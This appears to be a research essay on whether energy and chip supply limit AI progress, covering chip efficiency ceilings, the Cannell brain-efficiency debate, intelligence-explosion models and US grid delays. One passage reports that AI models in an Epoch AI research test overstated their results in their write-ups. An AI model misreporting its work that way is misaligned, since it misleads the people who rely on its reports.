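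At the 40% a year that Epoch AI reports, a 207-fold gain takes ln 207 ÷ ln 1.4 = 15.8 years, so chips would reach the ceiling around 2038, counting from the H100's release in 2022. The estimated gain is uncertain by a factor of five either way (one standard deviation), so it could be anywhere from 40-fold to 1,000-fold and take 11 to 21 years. Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, which has entries up to September 2026, still gives roughly the same rate. If chips have improved at that rate since 2022, they have already gained nearly fourfold, and a further gain of about 54-fold remains.

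AI that designed chips faster than people do could achieve the remaining efficiency gains in less than twelve years. But the limit on efficiency would stay the same unless AI also found a different way to build computers.

Some of NVIDIA's recent efficiency claims seem to exceed the ceiling, but they measure the text a model produces, not FLOP. *Scaling Token Factory Revenue and AI Efficiency by Maximizing Performance per Watt* reports that Blackwell, the generation after the H100's, produces up to 50 times more output per megawatt than its predecessor when running the model DeepSeek-R1, and that the next generation, Rubin, produces up to 10 times more than Blackwell. Together these make a 500-fold gain, though both figures are best cases from the company that sells the chips. Some of the gain comes from using 4-bit numbers, and some from faster memory and faster links between chips, which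 keep the arithmetic circuits from sitting idle.

The energy argument depends on useful output per joule, and raising FLOP/J isn't the only way to improve that. If 4-bit operations could do all the work of 16-bit ones, the ceiling would be about 3,400 times the H100's present 16-bit rate. Eliminating all the power used by the rest of the data centre would gain a factor of only 2.5, by Epoch AI's figures.

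New chips also spread quickly. Blackwell's share of all computing power rose from almost nothing in 2024 to about half, according to Axios, citing the research firm SemiAnalysis. An operator with a fixed power supply could therefore benefit from better chips within a few years.

### Forethought's estimate of the limits

Forethought combined the chip ceiling with similar estimates for software and chip production. It counts in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

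| Source of growth | Room for growth | How Forethought gets there |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software | about 10^12 | Gap between AI training and human learning, plus possible improvements on human learning |
| Chip technology, present type | about 10^2 | The 200-fold estimate by Ho and colleagues |
| Chip technology, up to the Landauer limit | about 10^6 in total | 3 × 10^19 FLOP/J, against about 10^13 now |
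| Chip production, solar power on Earth | about 10^5 | A 100-fold larger share of electricity for AI, and 3,000 times more energy captured |
| Chip production, all the Sun's output | about 10^14 in total | A further billion-fold from solar power in space |

Better software alone could multiply effective compute by about 10^12. Adding better chips could raise that multiplier to 10^18 on the same power, and adding more chips could raise it to 10^23 with energy captured on Earth.

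Two of Forethought's starting points are out of date. For software, it assumed that a lifetime of human learning takes 10^24 FLOP and that training GPT-6 would take 10^29, a gap of five orders of magnitude. It added another four to ten for data better than what people learn from and algorithms better than the brain's. But leading models have recently taken about 10^26 FLOP to train. From there, the same reasoning gives a gain of 10^6 to 10^12, with a midpoint of 10^9. For chip production, Forethought assumed that AI used 0.1 to 0.3% of the world's electricity. The 30 GW of AI capacity at the end of 2025 would use about 0.8% if it ran constantly at full power, so reaching 10 to 30% would be a 12- to 36-fold increase instead of 100-fold.

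The result depends less on the chip figure. Forethought doesn't give the numerical precision behind its 10^13 FLOP/J, which is seven times the H100's 16-bit rate, but a factor of seven matters little when the gap is in the millions. It matters more that only the first 200-fold improvement has a known route. Still, multiplying that improvement by the low end of the revised software range gives a 2 × 10^8-fold gain with no extra power.

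### Computing without erasing

The Landauer limit applies only to lost information, so a computer that lost none could in principle go below it. An ordinary AND gate takes two bits and outputs 1 only if both are 1. An output of 0 could have come from any of three input pairs, so information about the inputs is lost. A reversible gate keeps enough information to recover its inputs. For example, one such gate outputs the first bit unchanged, along with a second bit that is 1 if the two inputs differed and 0 if they matched.

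A long calculation made of such gates fills the memory with intermediate results, and erasing them would use up the energy the gates had saved. To avoid this, the computer can copy the answer into blank memory and then run the calculation in reverse, which turns the intermediate results back into blanks. This roughly doubles the number of steps.

The circuits must also move charge slowly. Charging a wire of resistance R and capacitance C to a voltage V over a time t wastes about (RC/t) × CV², so taking ten times as long wastes a tenth as much energy. Maintaining the same rate of work then takes ten times as many chips. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 in August 2023 at $30,000 and five years of electricity for it at about $3,000. At those prices, a buyer who replaced one fast chip with ten slow ones would spend another $270,000 on chips to save $2,700 on electricity.

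Errors also set a minimum on energy use, because when noise flips a bit, the machine gains a bit of unwanted information, and removing it is an erasure like any other. Cannell (2023), in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, adds that reversible circuits are larger, more complex and less tolerant of noise, and that engineers haven't worked out how to keep their parts synchronized. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020) records the physicist's even more negative view that additional energy use cancels any savings and that statistical physicists regard the idea as a non-starter. The Landauer argument doesn't rule out reversible computing, but it would be unwise to count on it when estimating what AI could do with a given amount of power.

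### Is the brain already near the limit?

Jacob Cannell, an engineer who writes about AI and neuroscience, has made the best-known case that hardware has little room left to improve. His case depends on the brain already being near the practical limit of energy efficiency, so that chips would use up most of the possible gains just by matching it. If the brain were instead a million times less efficient than that limit, chips could keep improving a million-fold after AI had matched it, and an intelligence explosion might compress decades of that progress into a short time.

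*Brain Efficiency* (Cannell, 2022) estimates the least power a brain could run on. The Landauer limit is about 0.018 electronvolts (eV), where 1 eV is 1.6 × 10^-19 joules.

1. At 0.02 eV, a bit flips almost half the time. At 0.1 eV the error rate is about 1%, and high reliability takes about 1 eV.
2. Cannell treats a wire as a row of tiles about a nanometre long, each of which spends this energy to pass a bit on. For all the wiring in a brain, signalling then takes 0.1 to 1 W.
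3. A synapse in effect multiplies a signal by the strength of a connection. Doing that with 8-bit accuracy takes about 100,000 charged particles at 0.1 eV each. At 10^14 or more of these operations a second, synapses need another 0.1 to 1 W.
4. The minimum is therefore 0.2 to 2 W. The brain uses about 10 W, so it is within a factor of ten or so of the limit, or fifty at most.

By the same method, Cannell put the graphics chips of 2021 within a factor of 10 to 100 of their own limits.

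Cannell's *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023) argues against a scenario in which an AI rewrites its own code, becomes vastly more efficient and overwhelms humanity within hours or days. It disputes Yudkowsky's claim that the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit. According to Cannell's follow-up, the brain performs 10^14 operations a second on 10 W, or 10^-13 joules per operation. A million-fold improvement would leave 10^-19 joules, less than 1 eV, for an operation that Cannell says needs about 10,000 eV. Gains that large would have to come from something other than energy per operation, and new chips take months or years to arrive.

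### What the physicists objected to

DaemonicSigil (2023), in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, replied that these are not limits of thermodynamics. A reliable bit needs a large store of energy, but a suitable circuit can recover most of that energy when it erases the bit, and need lose only kT ln 2. A digital 8-bit multiplication could in principle use less than 0.32 eV, thousands of times less than Cannell's analogue one. Moving a bit has no minimum energy loss; a hard drive coasting through space moves its bits without dissipating any energy. Cannell answered that the claim was only ever about conventional, irreversible computers, and acknowledged not having said so consistently enough.

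Conventional wires also waste energy. The physicist Steven Byrnes explained the losses differently in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023). Transistors need about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, while a signal on a wire would stand out from the noise at about 0.7 millivolts. Chips use the higher voltage for both, and because the loss grows with the square of the voltage, wires lose roughly a million times more energy than they need to. Avoiding that would take billions of microscopic voltage converters on each chip, or a new kind of switch that works at around a millivolt. Laboratories have built a few prototypes, but Byrnes doesn't expect them in commercial chips soon.

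Another critic, spxtr, checked Cannell's figure for wires against a real cable. In 100 metres of a commercial coaxial cable, a 1 W signal loses 0.906 W. The cable could carry up to 160 billion bits a second, which makes the loss about 0.06 fJ per bit per millimetre, compared with Cannell's lower bound of about 10 fJ. This shows that the bound isn't a law of physics, but not that chips can do as well, because a coaxial cable is far too thick to put on a chip. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who had organised a prize for checking Cannell's argument and given a talk in support of it, ended up "much more skeptical", according to the *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023).

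On thermodynamic limits, Yudkowsky's figure holds up reasonably well. If each synaptic operation erased ten bits, the brain would be using a few million times the Landauer minimum. Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020) reports that Riedel, a physicist, also thought it very unlikely that the brain is anywhere near that minimum. He gave the example of biological systems that use billions of molecules to communicate about five bits.

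Cannell did better on chips that people know how to make. Ho and colleagues estimated a ceiling of about 200 times the H100's energy efficiency, only a little above the top of Cannell's range. One of them, Ege Erdil, had shared the prize for criticising Cannell.

It is less clear how much of the 200-fold gain would take chips past the brain's efficiency. On Ho and colleagues' assumptions, the ceiling for 8-bit operations is about 1.2 × 10^15 FLOP/J. The brain performs 10^14 operations a second on 10 W, or 10^13 per joule, so chips could become about 120 times more efficient than a brain. But most of the brain's connections are inactive at any moment, and Cannell suggests that a chip might need 10^16 FLOP per second to do the same work. In that case the brain already does the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP/J, and chips would barely overtake it. The size of the advantage depends on how much of the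 chip's extra arithmetic better software could avoid.

### Paying for inefficiency with more power

The more damaging objections accept Cannell's physics. Vaniver, commenting on *Brain Efficiency*, compared brains with birds, which fly a long way on few calories. Aeroplanes became far more useful than birds without matching their energy efficiency, because jet fuel was cheap and passengers cared about speed. Brains evolved when food was scarce, but a computer can draw more power.

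A 10 W brain would use about $9 of electricity a year at ten cents a kilowatt-hour. Cannell estimates that a brain-scale AI on graphics chips would need about 1 kilowatt, a hundred times as much, and would cost around $2,000 a year to power and cool. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo replied that this cost is negligible for a machine able to do a person's job. Cannell agreed that energy is probably not a "taut constraint" on the first human-level AI, and has also noted that human workers cost 10,000 to 100,000 times as much as the raw energy they run on.

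Size can also make up for inefficiency. One reply to *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* was that a superintelligence could build a brain the size of a factory. A 1 GW power station could run a million brain-scale systems that each used 1 kilowatt. More power can also increase speed, up to a point. By Cannell's own estimate, running a brain-like circuit a million times faster would take about 10 megawatts. That much heat in the volume of a skull would make it hotter than the surface of the Sun, so engineers would have to spread the machine out, which would lengthen the wires and delay signals. But a small data centre uses 10 megawatts, and a circuit sped up by even a thousand times would do almost three years' thinking in a day.

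The part of Cannell's argument that still holds is about cost, and Ho and colleagues make the same point. Chips may keep getting cheaper, but once they stop becoming more energy-efficient, the price of electricity sets a minimum cost for computing. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, training a model with 10^26 operations on H100s at their rated peak takes about $2 million of electricity. At the efficiency ceiling for 16-bit operations, it would take about $10,000. Further savings would have to come from cheaper power, lower precision or fewer operations.

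The brain's example suggests that AI could save a lot of energy by learning with fewer operations. Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues (2026) note in *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI* that brains still learn and adapt on orders of magnitude less energy than AI. A brain running at 10 W for thirty years uses about 10^10 joules, while a training run of 10^26 operations on H100s uses at least 7 × 10^13, roughly 7,000 times as much. On Cannell's figures for the brain, a factor of 7 to 700 of that comes from the chips using more energy per operation. The remaining factor of 10 to 1,000 comes from the AI doing more operations to learn, which no improvement in FLOP/J would change.

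## Could better software keep AI improving on a fixed power supply?

Brains show that learning can take far fewer operations than AI now uses, but someone has to work out how. In a software-only intelligence explosion, AI does that research. Better algorithms let the same chips, using the same power, run more AI researchers or more capable ones, and those researchers find even better algorithms.

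Whether the loop speeds up or peters out depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write the rate at which algorithmic efficiency, A, improves as

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × (research effort)^λ

θ is a constant. φ describes how past progress affects new progress, and a value below 1 means that each further percentage gain is harder than the last. λ is at most 1, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If AI can fully replace human researchers, the number of AI researchers that fit on a fixed stock of chips is proportional to A. Suppose for the moment that research effort depends on nothing else. The rate of improvement is then proportional to A^(φ+λ), and growth accelerates if φ + λ is greater than 1.

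Small differences in φ + λ around 1 greatly affect how fast A grows. Suppose the first doubling of A takes six months. If φ + λ is 1.2, each doubling takes 13% less time than the one before, and the tenth takes 1.7 months. If φ + λ is 0.8, the tenth takes 21 months.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) roughly estimates that φ + λ = 1 for AI research, which is right on the boundary. Algorithmic efficiency has tripled each year, and so have research inputs, so each doubling of inputs has produced roughly one doubling of efficiency. But those inputs included computing for experiments, which would stop growing if the supply of power and chips did.

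### How fast algorithms are improving

The usual measure of algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the training computation needed for a given ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated it in three steps:

1. They used 1,324 scores on 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability.
2. They looked at three families of Meta's LLaMA models. Within a family, the models differ in size but share a training recipe, so differences in capability come from computation. Multiplying computation by e (about 2.7) added 0.168 units on average.
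3. After they allowed for growth in computation, the leading models still gained 0.297 units a year. Getting that much from computation alone would take e^(0.297/0.168), or about six times as much.

The central estimate is a sixfold improvement a year, but the range runs from no improvement to 50-fold. Estimates of how much computation helps differ across the three LLaMA families. Two give fourfold and fivefold, while the third gives 20-fold. The researchers are suspicious of the 20-fold figure but have no firm reason to drop it.

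The leading models have been gaining 0.55 units a year. The same data suggest that they would gain about 0.3 units a year if training runs stopped growing. At that rate, an improvement as large as the one from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5, which was 0.56 units, would take just under two years instead of one.

Most other estimates are lower. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives twofold to sixfold a year. Cunningham and colleagues note that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 model, fell 700-fold by 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. They also cite an estimate of tenfold a year for all the techniques that go into a model.

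Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in capabilities. His *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on LessWrong, adds that the figure covers all stages of training, though "most" leaves room for the largest models to have used more.

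Kaplan's comparison of older models, reported by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, shows where some of the gains came from. After the first stage of training, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 were almost equally good at predicting text, with losses of 0.904 and 0.902 (lower is better). But o3 scored 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale, while GPT-4o scored 127. GPT-4.5 had a clearly better loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. o3's higher score came mostly from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. Reinforcement learning also takes computation, so at least some of this gain required energy.

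### A cheaper answer need not use less energy

In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell much faster, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months. That is a 750-fold drop, while a rate of 13-fold a year would have produced a drop of less than 50-fold.

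The 13-fold yearly fall in price does not imply an equal fall in energy use, because the price of an answer also covers chips, buildings, staff and profit. At the 2023 prices in the previous section, an H100 cost ten times as much as the electricity to run it for five years. Halving the chip's price would have cut the combined cost by 45% without saving any energy. Competition between sellers can also lower prices without reducing energy use.

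Prices put a ceiling on energy use. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, four hundredths of a cent buys 4 watt-hours, so a question sold at that price can't use more unless the seller is losing money. The ceiling for the 30-cent question is 3 kilowatt-hours, though it may have used less. The ceiling fell 750-fold, but actual energy use may have fallen much less.

The figure also describes scores that some model has already reached. An intelligence explosion needs new abilities, and finding those takes research.

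### Experiments need power

Researchers need chips to test whether a new training method works. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, while final training runs took only 10%. On a fixed power supply, a million AI researchers would have to share about as many experiments as a thousand human researchers run now. The AI researchers would also need chips to run on, which would leave fewer for experiments. OpenAI has said that the share of its research computing used by AI coding agents grew 100-fold in six months.

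This is the main objection to a software-only explosion, and it means that limited energy could stop one even if algorithms could keep improving without limit. The objection is weaker the more easily thinking can replace experiments. Careful researchers can choose better experiments, design smaller ones and learn more from each. Economists measure this kind of replacement with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Suppose researchers' wages double relative to the price of computing. If σ is 2, companies use four times as much computing per researcher (2^2). If σ is 0.5, they use only 1.4 times as much (2^0.5), because the work needs researchers and computing in nearly fixed proportions.

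The table shows how σ affects research effort when computing is fixed and the number of researchers grows. Research effort starts at 1, and both inputs have equal weight in Whitfill and Wu's formula.

| σ | 10 times the researchers | 100 times | A million times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 250,000 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When σ is above 1, extra researchers keep adding to effort, and an explosion requires only that φ + λ be greater than 1. When σ is below 1, extra researchers can't raise effort past a certain level. An explosion would then require φ to be above 1, meaning that ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, because a constant number of human researchers would then be enough to cause an explosion.

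### Two estimates that disagree

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. For each company and year, they compared computing per employee with wages relative to the rental price of chips. They had 27 observations.

With computing measured in plain operations, the estimate was σ = 2.58. Chips became much cheaper relative to staff, and companies responded by using far more computing per person, as expected if computing can replace staff. On this estimate, a shortage of computing need not prevent an intelligence explosion.

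They then measured computing by the number of experiments a company could run at close to the scale of its largest models. If the largest models grow tenfold, each such experiment needs ten times the computation. By this measure, the cost of an experiment rose faster than the cost of a researcher, and companies still spent a growing share of their money on computing. The estimate was σ = −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and at zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

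The data don't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing. According to a news report, OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. They therefore assume that the number of large experiments a company could run stayed constant, and they warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. The estimate that 90% of OpenAI's computing went to experiments suggests a ratio of nine rather than a third. Using the wrong ratio would distort the results only if the true ratio changed over the decade.

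The first estimate, 2.58, also depends on the sample and on how the price of computing is calculated. It drops to 1.49 when the sample starts in 2020, with a standard error of 0.67, so the true value could easily be below 1. Calculating the price of computing another way gives 0.89. Whitfill and Wu describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but 2.58 and 0.89 are on opposite sides of 1, the threshold for whether an explosion is plausible. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

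Even if σ is zero, progress continues on a fixed power supply. Suppose research effort stays constant and φ is 0, so that A rises by the same amount every year. If A trebles in the first year, it grows by two thirds in the second and by 40% in the third. After ten years, A is 21 times its starting level, whereas trebling every year would have made it about 59,000 times that level. This progress would be useful, but too slow to count as an explosion.

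### Do small experiments show what works at scale?

Researchers could get around a shortage of large experiments by learning from small ones. If they can predict how a leading model will behave from a training run a thousandth the size, the same chips allow a thousand times as many experiments. In Whitfill and Wu's model, this advantage doesn't change the condition for an explosion if it stays constant. It would change the condition if AI became steadily better at predicting large runs from small ones, because the number of useful experiments would keep growing on the same power.

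Some evidence suggests that small training runs are a poor guide to large ones. Cunningham and colleagues cite work finding that algorithmic progress in the first stage of training has been about 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest. Some improvements hardly help until a model is large. If most improvements are like that, freezing training computation would also slow the gains from software, and the sixfold figure would be too high for a world with fixed power.

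Their appendix gives an extreme version of this, in which capability equals T, the training computation, multiplied by the smaller of A and T. If T is stuck at 100, raising A from 1 to 100 makes capability 100 times higher, but raising A further has no effect.

They also suggest a more hopeful explanation, that developers may have found methods that suit large models because they expected to train ever larger ones. On a fixed power supply, developers would have reason to look for methods that work without growth. Anthropic's smaller-than-expected training runs partly fit this view, but the company's total computing has kept growing, so the runs don't show how research would go without growth.

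### How much AI research does AI do?

The loop also needs AI that can do the research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports that Claude had some part in more than 90% of the work.

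AI leading a quarter of the work doesn't by itself make research much faster. If AI did that 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would take 74% as long, a speed-up of 1.35 times. Larger gains have to come from AI's help with the rest of the work.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining the actual speed-up for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams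 Building AI* (2026), which also notes that the speed-up falls to 1.4 when the comparison includes other companies' models.

METR saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is probably the best evidence against the experiment objection, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The evidence also comes from a company whose supply of chips and power was growing, and computing could become a bottleneck soon after that growth stops.

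*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, from October 2026, describes an Epoch AI test with much less encouraging results for AI's ability to do research. Epoch asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and their write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, even though they had already been exposed to the method.

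AI can speed up research considerably without inventing such methods, for instance by writing code, finding faults and tuning programs, but the gains may run out. Suppose two stages of training each use half the energy, and AI makes one of them 100 times more efficient. Training then uses 50.5% of the original energy, a slightly less than twofold improvement. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts. For a spurt to continue, AI has to start improving the other stage as well.

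They also calculate how strong the feedback must be to sustain itself. Suppose a new model scores one point higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index and makes research 15% more productive. If doubling research effort doubles algorithmic efficiency, algorithms eventually become about 15% more efficient. On past trends, that adds about one more point to the index (6.5 × 0.15 ≈ 1), so each gain leads to another of the same size. If a one-point gain raises research productivity by less than 15%, each gain leads to a smaller one.

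For early 2025 to spring 2026, they estimate a productivity gain of about 9% per point. Anthropic's models gained 16 points, while staff estimates of AI's effect on their productivity rose from roughly nothing to a fourfold increase (4^(1/16) = 1.09). They think fourfold is very likely too high, which would put the true figure below 9%.

In the METR report, published two months later, staff with access to Anthropic's best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. That doubling would meet the 15% mark if the newer model were at most about five points ahead of Mythos 5. But self-reports are weak evidence, and productivity is also the wrong measure, because a person who works 12 times faster still waits just as long for an experiment to finish.

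### When software gets ahead of the machines

Mikhail Burtsev, of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences, separates the strength of the feedback from the physical means to use it. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a reproduction number much like the one for an epidemic:

R = (share of the gain that gets through × gain in research productivity) ÷ rate at which research gets harder

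The share of AI's research that gets through is below 1 because some of it fails evaluation or never makes it into the next model. If R is 1.2, one unit of improvement leads to a further 1.2 units, then 1.44. If R is 0.8, it leads to a further 0.8 units, then 0.64.

More chips, money or staff speed up research but don't change R in the basic model, because the next improvement arrives sooner and the easy ideas run out sooner by the same factor. Once research is very fast, the pace depends on how long it takes to turn a discovery into a working successor. If R = 2 and each cycle takes six months, gains can double at most once every six months.

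Burtsev follows the process up to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broadly human-level ability, and then to superintelligence. Without feedback, AGI takes 24 years, a figure Burtsev chose to fit expert surveys. The gain in research productivity can be set freely, and the chosen value greatly affects the results.

| Gain in research productivity | Highest R | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
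| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 24 | 72 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

In every case with feedback, R falls again as the easy ideas run out. When the gain is 3, R drops below 1 well before AGI, but the head start remains.

Power and chips are a separate requirement, because a system of a given ability needs enough computing to run. Burtsev assumes that superintelligence needs 100 times as much computing as AGI and that available computing grows at a continuous rate of 25% a year. In the scenario with a gain of 3, the outcome depends on headroom, the computing available when software reaches AGI divided by the computing AGI needs.

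With a headroom of 8, there is always enough computing. It grows 19-fold in the 11.8 years to superintelligence, and 8 × 19 is more than the 100 needed. With a headroom of 2, AGI arrives on time, but superintelligence comes nearly four years late because there isn't enough computing to run it. With a headroom of 0.75, there isn't enough even for AGI, so AGI comes about a year late and superintelligence almost eight. R at any given level of ability is the same in all three cases, so the shortage delays when people can run these systems but doesn't change whether the research is self-amplifying.

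These values are all illustrative, and some look pessimistic. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total computing capacity of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. Even if the power supply stopped growing, more efficient chips could increase it by 40% a year.

The assumption that R stays the same is more doubtful, and it favours the software-only explosion. An AI system can't do research if nobody has the chips to run it, so a severe shortage should weaken the feedback as well as delay its results. Burtsev acknowledges that computing can affect R, by strengthening research or shortening the development cycle, but sets this aside to study the delay alone.

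The delay is much more serious in a fast explosion. With a gain of 15, software goes from AGI to superintelligence in 0.45 years, while computing grows by only 12%. Avoiding a delay would require starting with 89 times as much computing as AGI needs. With a headroom of 8, which was ample in the slower scenario, superintelligence would arrive about ten years after AGI.

That result depends almost entirely on the 100-fold requirement, which nobody has measured. Burtsev means it as the computation still needed after algorithms have improved. If instead superintelligence would take 100 times as much computation as AGI only if algorithms stayed the same, sixfold algorithmic progress each year would close the gap in 2.6 years with the same chips and power.

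## Is electricity holding back AI growth today?

How quickly AI developers can add computing depends on how quickly they can get chips and the electricity to run them. In the United States, many developers say that electricity is now the harder of the two to get. Despite delays in getting power, AI's electricity use has kept roughly doubling every year.

### How much power AI uses

Epoch AI's figure of 30 GW for the end of 2025 refers to capacity, and actual consumption is lower. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which works for the electricity industry, notes that a data centre with a peak capacity of 100 megawatts probably won't draw that much around the clock. Running 30 GW continuously for a year would take 263 terawatt-hours (TWh).

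The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that all data centres, including those that store files and stream video, used about 485 TWh in 2025. That is an average of 55 GW, or 1.5% of the world's electricity. AI used at most about half of the data centre total, and probably much less, because AI capacity reached 30 GW only at the end of the year.

The IEA projects that all data centres together will use 1,000 TWh of electricity a year by 2030, which implies a doubling time of just under five years. AI capacity is growing much faster. According to Epoch AI, the record for the power that computers at a single AI site can draw has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months. These rates mean that the largest sites get about 43% more computing from each watt every year, close to the 40% yearly improvement in chip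 efficiency.

Forecasts for 2030 differ widely. In August 2025, EPRI put AI capacity in the United States at 5 GW and expected more than 50 GW by 2030. The 5 GW figure was probably too low, because Epoch AI's worldwide count four months later was six times as high and much of that capacity is American. In July 2026, Ostrovsky projected up to 100 GW for the United States if current trends continue. Government data reported in Richter's *WHOOSH Goes Demand for Electricity* put the country's average output in 2025 at 517 GW, so 100 GW would be 19% of that.

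The highest forecast comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on AI infrastructure. In *US Grid Constraints*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026) expect American data centres of all kinds to add 21 GW in 2026 and 84 GW in 2030. If annual additions grow by the same percentage each year, they total about 236 GW over the five years. Even at half their capacity, those sites would draw 118 GW. The IEA projects that data centres worldwide will draw only 59 GW more in 2030 than in 2025, so at least one of these forecasts must be badly wrong.

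### Where the delays arise

A country can generate plenty of electricity over a year and still be unable to supply a new data centre, because its grid has to meet demand even in the hours when supply is tightest. Grid planners therefore count only the output they can rely on in those hours. A solar farm adds little to that total if the grid is most strained just after sunset, and each additional solar farm adds less than the last.

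Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues applied this kind of accounting to 40,000 American generators. Solar farms and batteries will each add more than 20 GW of nominal capacity a year, but all new sources together add barely 15 GW of firm capacity, which has to supply new factories as well as data centres. The researchers expect spare firm capacity to run out by 2027. PJM, the largest American grid, has already fallen about 6.5 GW short of the capacity it aimed to buy for 2027–28. In January, a Goldman Sachs analyst predicted that almost all American grids would lack critical spare capacity by 2030, according to Bloomberg Government's *Goldman Sachs Warns US Grids Face Power Crunch by 2030* (2026).

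Developers can build a gigawatt data centre in two years or less, according to Epoch AI (2025). Almost everything needed to power it takes longer. The figures below for grid connections come from Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026), and those for equipment and gas plants come from Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues.

| Step | Wait | Earlier wait |
| --- | --- | --- |
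| Connecting a power plant to the grid (median) | 55 months in 2023 | Under 20 months in 2005 |
| Delivery of a gas turbine | 3 to 4 years | About 18 months |
| Delivery of a power plant's main transformer | 3 to 4 years | About 18 months |
| An efficient large gas plant, from planning to operation | 4 to 6 years in some regions | – |

The equipment figures date from June 2026, and other estimates of the wait are longer. NYU DRI's *Power Is the First AI Policy* puts the wait for transformers at four or five years, and Knowledge Problem's *Booming AI Demand Collides With the Grid* says the wait for gas turbines is rising towards seven years.

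Much of the delay in connecting to the grid comes from how grid operators run the queue. Joining is nearly free and operators take requests in order, so developers file speculative requests, sometimes for the same project in several places. Works in Progress reports that developers have withdrawn 72% of the requests made since 2000. Each withdrawal can force the operator to redo its studies for the projects behind it. In October 2025, 143.5 GW of data centres were waiting to connect to the main Texas grid, whose record demand was 85.9 GW. Most of those data centres will probably never be built, but their requests still delay the ones that will.

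China doesn't have the same problem. After touring the country's AI hubs in 2025, the technology analyst Rui Ma reported that people there regarded energy as a "solved problem", according to Fortune (2025). China installed 429 GW of generating capacity in 2024, more than six times the net American addition, according to Mint's *The next phase of the AI race*. Part of the American shortage therefore results from American rules and institutions, and a different government could build faster with existing technology.

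### How a permit can stop a gigawatt

*What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) follows Oracle's Project Jupiter, a planned AI campus in New Mexico that has run into several of these obstacles. The developer wanted to power the campus with gas turbines on site. A plant that could emit more than 250 tons a year of a pollutant needs a full federal review, which may add years. A gas plant with good pollution controls reaches that limit for nitrogen oxides at around 260 megawatts, far less than the campus needs.

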